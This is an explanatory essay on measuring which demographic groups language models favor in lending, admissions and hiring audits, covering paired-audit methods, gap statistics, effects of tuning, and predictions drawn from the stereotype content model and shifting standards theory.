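# Predicting which groups aligned language models favor in lending, admissions and hiring

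## How the direction of a group preference is measured

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen job applicants, and researchers have also tested the models on loan and university admissions decisions. In many of these tests, a model treats two applicants differently even though they differ only in gender, race, disability or age. A systematic difference of this kind is a group preference. It has a size and a direction, where the direction is the group the model favors.

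Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 mortgage applications twice each, once under a name associated with White Americans and once under a name associated with Black Americans. Each application listed the applicant's name, credit score band, annual income, the amount requested, the loan as a share of the property's value, and the county. The model could only approve or deny. Its two answers differed in 22 cases, 12 favoring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a less even result in another loan test. They varied a single sentence about the applicant's religion, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

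Past results are a poor guide to which version will win a new test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tabulates eight earlier audits of language models. Two found an advantage for historically marginalized groups, four found a disadvantage, and two found a mixture. Even audits of the same model, GPT-3.5, had conflicting results.

Two theories from social psychology might predict better. The stereotype content model holds that people judge groups mainly on warmth and competence, and that these judgments shape how they treat the groups. Shifting standards theory holds that people judge a member of a group against what they expect of that group. No published study seems to test both theories on current models across lending, admissions and hiring. Anyone who wants predictions has to derive them from the theories and check them against audits run for other purposes, so they need to know exactly what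 those audits measure.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further until it follows instructions, and the result is a tuned model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models as they stood after each training step, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares four of these snapshots. The first is the base model. The second follows supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instructions with example responses. The third follows preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person (or a model standing in for people) rated as better. This training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The fourth follows training that rewards answers a program can check, such as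 the solution to a math problem.

Gadhia and colleagues call the direct evidence that the steps used to tune a language model reduce social bias mixed, although many people assume that they do. Comparing a base model with the finished tuned model measures the combined effect of all these steps, so a difference between the two may not come from preference training.

Base models are hard to test because one that receives a loan form and a request for a verdict may write more of the form instead of answering. Gadhia and colleagues, who studied stories about workers, gave their base model the opening of a story to complete and gave the tuned versions an instruction. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models on hiring in both base and tuned form and restricted each model's output to the name of one of two applicants. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in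 *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, matched ten tuned models with their base versions and left out another because its base version needed too many retries to give a valid answer.

### Paired audits and their cues

A paired audit submits the same application twice and changes only the cue that indicates group membership. The method is much older than language models. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) recounts that enforcement of US fair housing law has long relied on pairs of home buyers with similar backgrounds and needs. If an agent steers the two toward different areas, the difference is evidence of discrimination. In a 2004 study of hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively White or Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same kind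 of test to fourteen language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. The two applications given to a model can be identical except for the cue, whereas two human testers always differ in other ways too.

Names are the most common cue, and in lending they are often the realistic one. The fintech lender in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) could not legally collect applicants' protected traits, so its auditors had to estimate race and gender from names. But *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that names also hint at social class and that models may detect them unevenly. A small gap between groups could therefore mean that the model treats them alike or that it barely detected the cue.

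Explicit labels leave no doubt about an applicant's group, but they make the application less realistic. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, describes each applicant directly, for instance as a young Black woman. Wang and colleagues add a block to each résumé that states gender, race and disability status, the last of which a name can't signal. Other cues fall between names and explicit labels. Bone and colleagues signal age by graduation year, and the gender tests of Arcuschin and colleagues change "Neil" to "Neila", swap the pronouns, or add a word such as "male" to a job title.

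When an audit shows the model both applicants at once, the order in which they are listed affects the result. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), six models had to choose between identically qualified candidates, and all favored the one listed first. The main runs always listed the candidate from the privileged group first, which could make a model appear to favor that group. When the researchers averaged over both orders, the models leaned toward the marginalized candidate. Bone and colleagues guard against this order effect by running every comparison ten times in each order. The form of the answer can also matter. In Lukk's tests on charity appeals, the direction of the preference changed between ratings and rankings.

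### Four measures

In a hypothetical example, a model decides 1,000 loan applications, each sent once under a woman's name and once under a man's. It approves both versions of 560 applications and denies both versions of 380. In 40 cases it approves only the woman's version, and in 20 only the man's.

Women then have 600 approvals and men 580, for approval rates of 60 and 58 percent. The approval gap is the difference between the two rates, here 2 percentage points in favor of women. Hiring studies call the same quantity a callback gap. Its sign depends on which group's rate is subtracted from the other's. A positive race gap favors White applicants in the tables of Gao and colleagues and Black applicants in those of Bone and colleagues.

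The log ratio of selection rates is the natural logarithm of one group's rate divided by the other's. Here it is ln(600/580), about 0.034, so the model approves women 3.4 percent more often than men. Zero means equal rates, and a negative value would mean the model approves men more often. When both rates are low, a gap of a few percentage points can be a large relative difference. In the 2004 résumé experiment, résumés with White names received 50 percent more callbacks, but the gap was only about 3.2 points because employers called back few applicants of either group.

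Wang and colleagues report their results as log ratios. Their models choose between two résumés that differ in both qualifications and demographics, and a regression separates the weight on gender from the weights on education, experience and skills. For tuned models, the figure for women is +0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, the models select women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times in 100 when choosing between the two.

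Where a model gives a score instead of a verdict, the usual measure is the average effect of one attribute on the rating. Chupilkin varies gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two values each, which makes 32 profiles. For any one attribute these form 16 pairs that are alike in everything else. The effect of attribute *j* is the average difference within those pairs, taken over all *M* models:

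$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{x_{-j}}\left[\mu_m(1,x_{-j})-\mu_m(0,x_{-j})\right]$$

Here μ is a model's mean rating of a profile, 1 and 0 are the two values of the attribute, and x₋ⱼ stands for the other four attributes. On a scale from 0 to 100, 18 models rated women's loan applications 0.53 points above men's, and Black applicants' 0.94 points above White applicants'. The practical effect is hard to judge because every applicant had the same income of $50,000 and the same credit score of 680, and a shift of less than a point changes the outcome only for someone right at the lender's cutoff. The top of the scale can also limit the differences that ratings show. In the hiring version, the average rating was 94.68, and about one in seven ratings was 100.

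None of these three numbers shows whether a gap could be luck. For paired yes-or-no decisions the standard check is McNemar's test. It ignores every pair in which both versions got the same answer, since such a pair favors nobody, and compares the remaining two counts, *b* and *c*:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

With the invented counts of 40 and 20, the statistic is 361/60, or about 6.0. If the model favored neither version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4 percent of the time. If the model had instead approved only the woman in 200 cases and only the man in 180, the gap could still be 2 points, but the statistic would drop to 0.95, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

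Real audits cover the same range. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 favored the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 points that is far beyond chance. They drew four pairs from each job posting, so the pairs were not fully independent, but the result held when they resampled whole postings. In the mortgage test, the split was 12 to 10, and a model with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven with probability 0.83. This does not prove equal treatment, because the margin of error with 1,500 pairs is roughly 0.6 points either way, about the size of several gaps that Gao and colleagues found in newer models.

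### What training can do to a gap

Suppose a base model approves women 6 percentage points less often than men. Training could change that gap in four ways. The figures are again invented, and a minus sign means the model approves women less often than men.

| Effect of training | Base gap | Tuned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | −6 | 0 |
| Shrinkage | −6 | −2 |
| Amplification | −6 | −12 |
| Overcorrection | −6 | +4 |

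Amplification enlarges a gap between groups without changing which group it favors. Overcorrection reverses the gap, so that it favors the group it previously put at a disadvantage. The term "overcorrection" describes only this change in direction. Whether favoring a disadvantaged group is a fault is disputed.

The ten hiring comparisons by Bone and colleagues include gaps that shrank, changed sign or grew between the base and tuned models. In Google's Gemma 3, the gap for Black applicants relative to White ones went from −7.1 points in the base model to −0.2 in the tuned one. The gap was removed for practical purposes, though strictly it only shrank. In IBM's Granite 4, the same gap went from −6.5 to +1.0, which could be overcorrection or removal with some noise, depending on the uncertainty around the +1.0. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 favored women by 3.3 points before tuning and by 9.8 after.

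Nemotron's base model already favored women, and tuning amplified that preference. Someone who audited only the tuned model, with its large advantage for women, could easily conclude that the developers had overcorrected a bias against women. A gap of +4 in a tuned model is equally consistent with overcorrection from −6, amplification from +1, and shrinkage from +9. A gap of zero may mean that training removed a preference or that there never was one.

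Whether training removes a bias or overcorrects it may also depend only on how long the training runs. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment in which preference training steadily lowered Llama 3's score on a stereotype measure where 50 means parity. Precise settings could bring the score close to 50, but without them the bias reversed. The score measures stereotypes in text rather than decisions about applicants, so the experiment shows that overcorrection is possible but not how common it is in lending or hiring.

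A base gap is needed, but it has to be interpreted carefully. Granite 4 showed no age gap before tuning and a gap of 10 points against older applicants afterwards, a new preference that fits none of the four rows. A base gap of zero can also be uninformative, because the model may not be assessing the applications at all. Tripathy and Buckmann mention that the base version of their Gemma model approved every mortgage whatever the credit risk, apparently because the letter for "approve" was the likelier one. On a larger scale, Wang and colleagues found that applicants' qualifications explained almost nothing about their base models' choices and a good deal about their tuned models' choices. A base model that chooses nearly at random will show a small gap for that reason alone, so part of any later "amplification" may just be the model starting to respond to what is in the application.

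Most audits have no base model to compare with. Chupilkin tested only finished models and does not settle what caused the rating differences. Gao and colleagues compare older models with newer ones and suggest that changes in tuning turned a preference for White names into one for Black names. This is plausible, but the models also have different base models, which could explain the change equally well.

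## What the stereotype content model predicts

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) derives the stereotype content model's two dimensions, warmth and competence, from what people want to know about a stranger. They want to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and whether the stranger can act on those intentions (competence). Warmth covers traits such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and competence covers skill, intelligence and efficiency.

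The theory also explains where these beliefs come from. People see a group as competent if its members have money and prestigious jobs. They see a group as cold if it appears to compete with the majority for jobs or public money, and as warm if it competes with nobody. If a group's position changes, its stereotype should change too. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) gives the example of Chinese migrants to the United States. Nineteenth-century Americans saw Chinese railroad laborers as neither competent nor trustworthy. When later migrants became known as entrepreneurs and technical experts, the stereotype shifted to very competent but still not warm.

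Most of the numbers below come from a study in which Fiske and colleagues had 148 Massachusetts undergraduates rate 25 groups on five-point scales. The students reported how American society viewed each group rather than their own opinions, which made it easier to give unflattering answers. The researchers dropped drug dealers as an outlier. Across the other 24 groups, perceived status correlated with perceived competence at 0.98, and perceived competition correlated with warmth at −0.64. Within individual students' answers, the correlations averaged 0.88 and −0.31, so the claim about competition has weaker support than the claim about status.

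Nineteen of the 24 groups had significantly different scores for warmth and competence. Elderly and disabled people scored high on warmth but low on competence, while rich people, Asians and Jews scored high on competence but not especially high on warmth. Christians and middle-class people scored high on both traits, and homeless people and welfare recipients scored low on both. In this model, people can like a group and still pass over its members, whereas earlier research had mostly treated prejudice as simply dislike.

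### From stereotypes to treatment

*The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) connects these ratings to decisions by linking each trait to a kind of behavior. Warmth governs active behavior, so people go out of their way to help groups they consider warm and harass or attack groups they consider cold. Competence governs passive behavior, so people cooperate with groups they consider competent when it suits them and neglect those they consider incompetent. The evidence came from two correlational studies with 616 participants, one of which used a representative US sample, and two experiments with 350.

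Emotions connect stereotypes to behavior. People admire groups that seem warm and competent, pity those that seem only warm, envy those that seem only competent, and feel contempt for those that seem neither. Pity leads to both help and neglect, so people may fuss over an older person on one occasion and ignore them on another. *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, a Norwegian replication with 244 participants, supported this chain from stereotype through emotion to behavior, although it found one mediating emotion per behavior where the theory expects two. The predictions below go straight from ratings to decisions, so they can apply to a language model whether or not it has anything like these emotions.

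Decisions about loans, university places and jobs are hard to classify in this scheme. Rejecting an applicant could be seen as neglect, in which case competence should be decisive, but accepting one could be seen as active help, in which case warmth should be. The two readings predict opposite results for a group with a mixed stereotype.

### Tests on human decisions

In *Predicting human behavior toward members of different social groups*, Jenkins, Karashchuk and colleagues (2018) tested the link between stereotypes and behavior by asking 304 people online to split $10 with each of 20 recipients. The players knew one fact about each recipient, such as an occupation or a nationality. In some rounds a dollar given was worth three to the recipient, and in others a dollar kept was worth three to the player. When a dollar was worth the same to both, homeless recipients got $5.05 on average, elderly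 ones $4.91 and lawyers $1.70.

A separate group of 251 people rated the recipients on 31 traits, which the researchers condensed into ratings of warmth and competence. Players gave more to recipients who seemed warmer and less to those who seemed more competent. A model of giving that used both ratings explained 68 percent of the variation in the shares given, compared with 46 percent for a model without them. When the researchers predicted the share given to each recipient from a model fitted to the others, it still explained 61 percent. The estimates from the online players predicted giving by 193 Berkeley undergraduates about equally well.

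Jenkins and colleagues took callback rates from a Canadian field experiment in which employers received résumés under 44 different names, and had 119 people rate the names for warmth and competence. The ratings predicted callbacks better than chance. As in the money game, warmth helped and competence hurt, and the effect of warmth was about three times as large. Competence hurt even though an employer, unlike a player in the game, gains from the other person's competence. The ratings also predicted how often US professors answered requests for mentoring from prospective students with 20 different names. This test is the closest of these to university admissions, and none of them covers lending.

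It seems unlikely that employers avoid applicants because their names suggest competence. The negative sign may be partly statistical, since it is hard to separate the effects of two ratings that rise and fall together. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) gathered callback rates from 21 hiring experiments in the United States and Canada, with 592 cues to applicants' group membership, and had 787 people rate the cues. Warmth and competence correlated at 0.78 across names, so the researchers merged them into a single score for how favorable an impression a name makes.

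In the eight experiments that used names, better impressions correlated with more callbacks, at 0.33. But results varied so much between experiments that the researchers estimated the correlation in a new one could fall anywhere from −0.40 to 0.81, so there might be no relationship or a reversed one. Analyzed separately, warmth correlated with callbacks at 0.34 and competence at 0.26, though the second figure could be chance (p = 0.09). Competence therefore looks mildly helpful here and mildly harmful in the analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, and neither study is enough to tell which is right.

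For cues other than names, such as a line on the résumé about disability, sexuality or parenthood, Gallo and colleagues found no reliable relationship between impressions and callbacks. In several of these categories, a better impression went with more callbacks in one experiment and fewer in another. Some categories had only a few cues, so the test was weak, but predictions about disabled applicants still have little support from real hiring.

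The correlation of 0.78 also fits poorly with the theory's distinctive claim that many groups score high on one trait and low on the other. Raters who saw only a name mostly formed one overall impression, good or bad. If language models respond to names in the same way, an audit that uses names will rarely show the mixed pattern, and one that states "disabled" or "aged 62" outright is more likely to show it.

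### When the stereotype does not fit the job

The same stereotype can help an applicant for one job and hurt an applicant for another, because the job determines how much warmth and competence each count. Someone from a group with a reputation for kindness but not for skill should do better when applying to a nursery than to an engineering firm. Psychologists call a mismatch between the stereotype and the job a lack of fit.

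Some field evidence supports this. Di Stasio and Larsen (2020), in *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace*, varied applicants' gender and ethnicity independently in an experiment in five European countries. Employers preferred White women to men for jobs that women usually do. Women of color had no such advantage over men of the same race, and Black and Middle Eastern men faced the strongest racial discrimination in jobs that men usually do. So a prediction for women in general can fail for a particular group of women, and adding a gender effect to a race effect will not correct the prediction.

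Other results suggest that the relative importance of warmth and competence depends on the setting. PsyPost's *Remote work increases recruiters focus on competence over warmth* (2023) describes an experiment in which 298 recruiters imagined filling a vacancy at their own company. They tended to choose a very warm, moderately competent candidate over a very competent, moderately warm one, but recruiters who worked remotely saw the very competent candidate as more suitable. Two of Gallo and colleagues' experiments covered enough different jobs to compare job types. In one, competence was most strongly correlated with callbacks in technical jobs, and warmth seemed to help in entry-level jobs and hurt in technical ones. In the other, competence was correlated with slightly fewer callbacks in both types of job. Most of these correlations were too uncertain to rely on.

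The largest test goes against the idea. *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* (Veit, Arnu and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the responses of 13,162 European employers to fictitious applications, some of which described the applicant as warm or competent. Signs of competence raised invitations slightly, but signs of warmth had no effect, and what the job demanded made little difference. Neither kind of sign reduced ethnic discrimination, which suggests that telling employers about a person's traits does not undo what they believe about the group.

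This tests the theory only indirectly, because a sentence about an individual differs from a group stereotype. But if employers wanted warm people for some jobs, evidence of warmth should have helped applicants for those jobs. Veit and colleagues studied real employers who believed the applicants were real, so their result deserves more weight than the choices of recruiters imagining a vacancy. It suggests that competence counts for more than warmth in hiring, and that job fit matters less than the theory predicts.

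### A formula for the gap

The theory can be turned into a prediction by adding up two terms:

$$\text{gap}_{g,d}=w^{C}_{d}\,\Delta C_g+w^{W}_{d}\,\Delta W_g$$

Here *g* is a group and *d* a decision domain. ΔC is the group's competence rating minus that of the group it competes with, and ΔW is the same difference for warmth. The two *w*'s are the domain's weights on competence and warmth. A positive gap favors group *g*. This formula is derived from the theory but does not appear in the work of Fiske or Cuddy. It predicts only the direction of the gap, because nothing converts rating points into percentage points of approval. Gallo and colleagues found that ratings differed by only 2 to 7 points out of 100, both between Black and White names and between men's and women's names. Yet Black names received about 20 percent fewer callbacks than White names, while women's names received about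 as many as men's.

The ratings come from the 148 students. Fiske and colleagues sorted the groups into clusters with similar scores and published each cluster's average:

| Cluster includes | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 |
| Women, White people, middle-class people | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Black people, young people, blue-collar workers | 3.16 | 3.14 |
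| Disabled people, elderly people | 2.28 | 3.73 |

Women can be compared with men, Black people with White people, and elderly people with young people. The students did not rate people without disabilities, so the cluster of White and middle-class people has to stand in for them. Subtracting one row from another gives the differences that go into the formula:

| Comparison | ΔC | ΔW |
|---|---|---|
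| Women and men | −0.51 | +0.56 |
| Black and White people | −0.62 | −0.65 |
| Disabled people and the stand-in group | −1.50 | −0.06 |
| Elderly and young people | −0.88 | +0.59 |

For individual groups, Fiske and colleagues report only the competence rating minus the warmth rating, which is −0.44 for women and +1.09 for men. These differ by 1.53 points, while the cluster averages imply a difference of 1.07, so women's stereotype is more mixed than the table suggests. The figure is +0.26 for Black people and +0.48 for White people. These figures imply that Black people's disadvantage is somewhat larger on competence than on warmth, while the cluster averages show it as about the same on both.

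Three-quarters of the raters were women, which is another limitation. The researchers suggest that the cluster containing women scored well because it described the participants. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because in *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across Gender Subgroups*, women's and men's ratings of various kinds of women and men differed significantly in only 2 of 84 cases. The age of the ratings is a more serious limitation, since under the theory stereotypes change as groups gain or lose status. Raters may also have pictured "elderly people" as much older than a 58-year-old job applicant.

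An application also reveals more about a person than their group. In an earlier study by Fiske and colleagues, participants put Black professionals in the competent cluster with rich people, and put poor Black people with poor White people and welfare recipients. They placed businesswomen among the competent groups and housewives among the warm ones. A high income on a Black applicant's mortgage application may therefore evoke the stereotype of Black professionals, which could shrink or eliminate the predicted gap between Black and White applicants. The predictions below fit best where the application gives little information about class or occupation.

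No study supplies the weights, so they have to be assumed. For lending, suppose competence gets 0.7 and warmth 0.3. A lender mainly wants to know whether a borrower can repay, but also whether the borrower is trustworthy, and trustworthiness counts as warmth in these ratings. For admissions, suppose 0.6 and 0.4, on the view that essays and recommendation letters leave more room for character. Hiring needs two sets of weights if job fit matters at all, and here they are 0.8 and 0.2 for a technical job and 0.2 and 0.8 for a job in care work. For women who apply for a loan, the formula then gives

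$$0.7\times(-0.51)+0.3\times 0.56=-0.357+0.168\approx-0.19$$

The result is negative, so the prediction is that men have the advantage.

### Predicted directions

The table shows the group that each calculation favors, with the formula's value in brackets. The last column shows whether the direction could change if the two weights had other positive values.

| Comparison | Lending | Admissions | Hiring, technical job | Hiring, care job | Depends on the weights? |
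|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men (−0.19) | Men (−0.08) | Men (−0.30) | Women (+0.35) | Yes |
| Black and White applicants | White (−0.63) | White (−0.63) | White (−0.63) | White (−0.64) | No |
| Disabled and nondisabled applicants | Nondisabled (−1.07) | Nondisabled (−0.92) | Nondisabled (−1.21) | Nondisabled (−0.35) | No |
| Older and younger applicants | Younger (−0.44) | Younger (−0.29) | Younger (−0.59) | Older (+0.30) | Yes |

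All four entries for women depend on the relative weights of competence and warmth. The theory predicts that models favor men when competence has more than about 52 percent of the total weight, and women otherwise. The admissions entry is close to a tie, and a slightly larger weight on warmth would reverse it. An audit that found women ahead in admissions or lending would be weak evidence against the theory, because a defender could adjust the weights afterwards. Testing the theory on gender requires either fixing the weights in advance or checking whether women do better in care jobs than in technical ones. The second test needs only the assumption that warmth counts for more in care work.

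For older applicants the turning point is about 40 percent, so the entries for lending, admissions and technical jobs would hold under moderate changes in the weights. They depend more on the comparison group. If middle-class people replace young people as the standard, the differences become −1.50 for competence and −0.06 for warmth, and older applicants are at a disadvantage in every column, including care work. *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception* reports the same pattern in separate ratings for the two groups, with the elderly far below middle-class people on competence (0.79 against 2.38) and only a little below on warmth (1.60 against 1.80).

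Black applicants are at a disadvantage under any positive weights because their group scores lower on both traits. The prediction that disabled applicants are at a disadvantage is nearly as firm in theory, because the competence difference is large and the warmth difference is close to zero. It would fail if competence counted against an applicant, as it did in the money game. With the weights that Jenkins and colleagues found there, roughly +3 for warmth and −1 for competence, women, disabled people and older people would have the advantage in every domain, and only Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage. A language model might produce that pattern if it treated applications as appeals for help instead of assessing them on their merits.

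## What shifting standards theory predicts

Shifting standards theory, which the psychologists Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis developed with colleagues in the early 1990s, explains how people can hold a stereotype about two groups and still rate their members alike. Its predictions depend most on the form of the answer, whereas the stereotype content model makes the same prediction whether a language model rates an applicant, ranks several or sets a salary.

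Michelle Obama is 5'11" and Barack Obama is 6'1", so the title of Biernat's essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Michelle Obama Is Taller Than Barack Obama*, is false. But she is very tall for a woman, while he is only tall for a man, and people usually leave out the "for a woman". Biernat argues that the same thing happens with traits such as competence and leadership, which can't be measured objectively the way height can. If people expect less leadership from women than from men, they mean less leadership when they call a woman a "great leader" than when they call a man one.

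### How a scale can hide a stereotype

According to the theory, a judge's expectation about an applicant's group affects the judge's impression of the applicant, so the same evidence leaves a slightly worse impression when the group is expected to do worse. The judge then has to put that impression on a scale. Answers such as "good", "very competent" or "4 out of 5" have no fixed meaning, so the judge reads them relative to the group. Biernat calls these scales subjective. The worse impression shows on common scales, which include dollars, inches and test scores, because they mean the same for everyone, and rankings, because they put everyone in one order.

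Two equations capture these steps. They are a simplification derived from the theory, not a formula that its developers use:

$$p_g=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,m_g\qquad\qquad r_g=p_g-\kappa\,m_g$$

Here *x* is what the application shows and *m* is what the judge expects of group *g*. The impression *p* is a mixture of the two, with weight λ on the expectation. The rating is *p* on a common scale and *r* on a subjective scale, where *r* is *p* minus some part κ of the expectation.

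In a hypothetical example, two applicants to a graduate program have files worth 80 points each. The judge expects 70 points from one applicant's group and 60 from the other's. With λ at 0.3, the impressions are 77 and 74, so a common scale shows a gap of 3 points. What a subjective scale shows depends on κ:

| Shift in standards (κ) | Group expected to reach 70 | Group expected to reach 60 | Result |
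|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 68 | The gap shrinks |
| 0.3 | 56 | 56 | The gap disappears |
| 1 | 7 | 14 | The gap reverses |

The theory predicts that the group expected to do worse will do better in ratings than on a common scale. The difference may, but need not, be large enough to put that group ahead in the ratings.

Biernat's essay gives several examples of full reversal. In one, participants judged women to be more "financially successful" than men but thought the same women earned less money. In another, participants called a female applicant for a chief of staff position more "competent" than an identical man but judged her to have less skill. Biernat and Manis also demonstrated the effect with racial stereotypes in *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments* (1994), using the stereotypes that White people have more verbal ability than Black people and that Black people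 are more athletic.

Bosak, Sczesny and Eagly, in *Communion and Agency Judgments of Women and Men*, ran a more controlled test with 256 people in libraries, museums and coffee shops in Chicago. Each participant judged an average man or an average woman on traits such as dominance and competitiveness. Some used a subjective seven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Others estimated the person's score on a personality test from 0 to 100, with 50 as the population average. The researchers converted both sets of answers to a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Participants rated men 6.2 points higher than women when estimating test scores, but only 0.4 points higher when using the seven-point scale.

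The stereotype sometimes appeared even on the subjective scale, where participants rated "an average woman in our society" as less assertive than the average man. When the woman was described as working full-time, the difference was no longer reliable, and when she was described as a homemaker, participants rated her as more assertive than a male homemaker. According to the theory, people compare women in general with men, but compare a particular kind of woman with other women. A job or loan application describes a particular person, so it should trigger the shift to comparison within the group.

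The results for warm traits, such as sympathy and gentleness, were mixed. Women were ahead by 9.2 points on the estimated test scores and 4.4 on the subjective scale, the shrinkage the equations predict. But information about the person's role changed the judgments in the same way on both scales, which Bosak and colleagues count against the theory.

### A lower bar for promise and a higher bar for proof

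The theory's other half concerns how much evidence people demand. In *Gender- and Race-Based Standards of Competence* (1997), Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz distinguish the minimum standard, which is the evidence needed to suspect that someone has an ability, from the confirming standard, which is the evidence needed to be sure of it. In two simulations of applicant evaluation, participants set lower minimum standards but higher confirming standards for women than for men, and for Black applicants than for White applicants. When people expect little of a group, even a modest success by one of its members attracts notice. But a large success conflicts with the expectation, so people want more proof that ability was the cause.

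Suppose an employer shortlists men with at least five strengths on their résumés and women with at least four, but hires only men with at least eight and women with at least nine. Gender then changes the outcome only for applicants with exactly four strengths, of whom only the women are shortlisted, and those with exactly eight, of whom only the men are hired. An audit that used only outstanding and hopeless applicants would find no bias.

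Biernat and Kathleen Fuegen tested the idea in *Shifting Standards and the Evaluation of Competence* (2001). In their simulated hiring task, women were more likely than men to make the shortlist but less likely to be hired. This result is the most direct support for the prediction that an employer can favor a group at one stage and disfavor it at the next.

Another pair of experiments on hiring stages gave a different result. In *Separating gender biases in screening and selecting candidates for hiring and firing*, participants narrowed a field of 18 women and 18 men with comparable credentials and then made a final choice. Bias appeared only in the final choice, and when hiring, both male and female participants favored candidates of their own sex. The stage mattered, as the theory predicts, but women had no advantage in the early stage, and female participants were not biased against them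 in the final one.

Field experiments on race are a bigger problem for the theory. A callback offers an interview, not a job, so it seems to require meeting only a minimum standard. The theory would then predict an advantage for Black applicants. But Watkins (2022), in *Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time*, cites an analysis by Quillian and colleagues of 24 field experiments from 1989 to 2015, in which white applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants.

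A defender of the theory could reply that a callback already requires a confirming standard, because interviews take time and employers offer only a few. That may be right, but the theory predicts nothing if its supporters can classify a decision after seeing the result. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which standard a decision calls for.

The wording of the question may also matter. *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence* (Foschi, Ndobo and Faure, 2019) reviewed 17 experiments on whether people demand more evidence of competence from one group than from another. Asking specifically about competence often limited this double standard, which was more likely to appear with broader questions, such as whether a candidate was suitable. Two yes-or-no audits could therefore get different results if one asks whether the applicant is competent and the other asks whether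 the applicant is suitable.

### Praise and scarce places

In Biernat and Theresa Vescio's *She Swings, She Hits, She's Great, She's Benched* (2002), participants played the manager of a mixed-gender softball team. They cheered women more than men for hitting a single, but they were also more likely to bench women or give them the least important positions. Praise is not limited, so a manager can cheer a woman for doing well by the standard for women. But a team has a limited number of positions, and to fill one the manager has to compare her with the men who could also play there.

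Vescio calls this pattern "praise but no raise". SPSP reports that it also appeared in an academic task, where women received more praise than comparable men but were less likely to be chosen as team captain.

The same essay describes a case at a Wall Street law firm that fits the theory less well. Supervisors wrote more favorable comments about junior women than about junior men but gave the women lower numerical ratings. A rating looks like a subjective scale, so the theory suggests the women should have done relatively well on it. They probably did worse because the ratings counted toward promotion, which would have encouraged supervisors to compare all the junior attorneys with one another.

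Readers therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone which kind of scale an audit used. In the Chicago experiment, the estimated test scores from 0 to 100 formed a common scale because the instructions set 50 as the population average. A prompt to rate a loan applicant from 0 to 100 usually names no comparison group, so standards can shift. If the prompt adds that the bank will lend to the ten highest-rated applicants, the same ratings work more like a ranking.

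Money is a clearer common scale, but only for the person setting the amount. *Using the shifting standards model of stereotype‐based judgments* (2021) applies the theory to people's opinions of pay decisions and proposes that shifting standards help maintain racial wage gaps. If people expect Black employees to earn less, the same salary may look generous for a Black employee and ordinary for a White one. An audit that asks a model whether an offer is "fair" therefore uses a subjective scale, even though the offer is in dollars.

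### Experiments that do not fit

Several well-known hiring experiments found bias in the same direction in every format. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), 127 science professors assessed an application for a laboratory manager position under either a man's or a woman's name. They chose a higher starting salary for the man, as the theory predicts. But they also rated him more competent and more hireable, so the ratings did not hide the bias. The equations allow this if the professors shifted their standards only a little. In that case, the rating gap should be smaller than the salary gap once both are in comparable units.

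An experiment by Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci found the opposite preference. Faculty members ranked three fictitious candidates for a professorship, a man and a woman with similar qualifications and a weaker third candidate. They ranked the well-qualified woman first 67 percent of the time, according to WVTF's *Could it be researchers find a hiring bias that favors women* (2015). Faculty preferred her to the similarly qualified man in every field except economics, where they split evenly. Women also scored higher when faculty rated a single candidate. If these professors had expected less of women, they should have ranked the man first. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* (Ceci and Williams, 2015) reports that women had no such advantage over more accomplished men.

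The professors may not have expected less of women who had reached this stage of their careers, in which case the theory does not apply because there was no lower expectation to shift toward. Or they may have wanted more women in their departments, and this deliberate preference may have outweighed any effect of the stereotype. Both explanations could also apply to language models, whose developers try to train stereotypes out of them.

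In a recent thesis supervised by Biernat, Watkins had 661 participants across two studies rate an applicant after seeing a résumé, again after an interview and again after a writing sample. The interview went very well, moderately well or badly. In the full sample, there was little evidence of gender or race bias in either the hiring decisions or the judgments on common scales. White participants did favor the man over the woman when both had performed moderately well. This fits the idea that bias affects borderline applicants most, but the result comes from one subgroup, and there was no comparable pattern for race.

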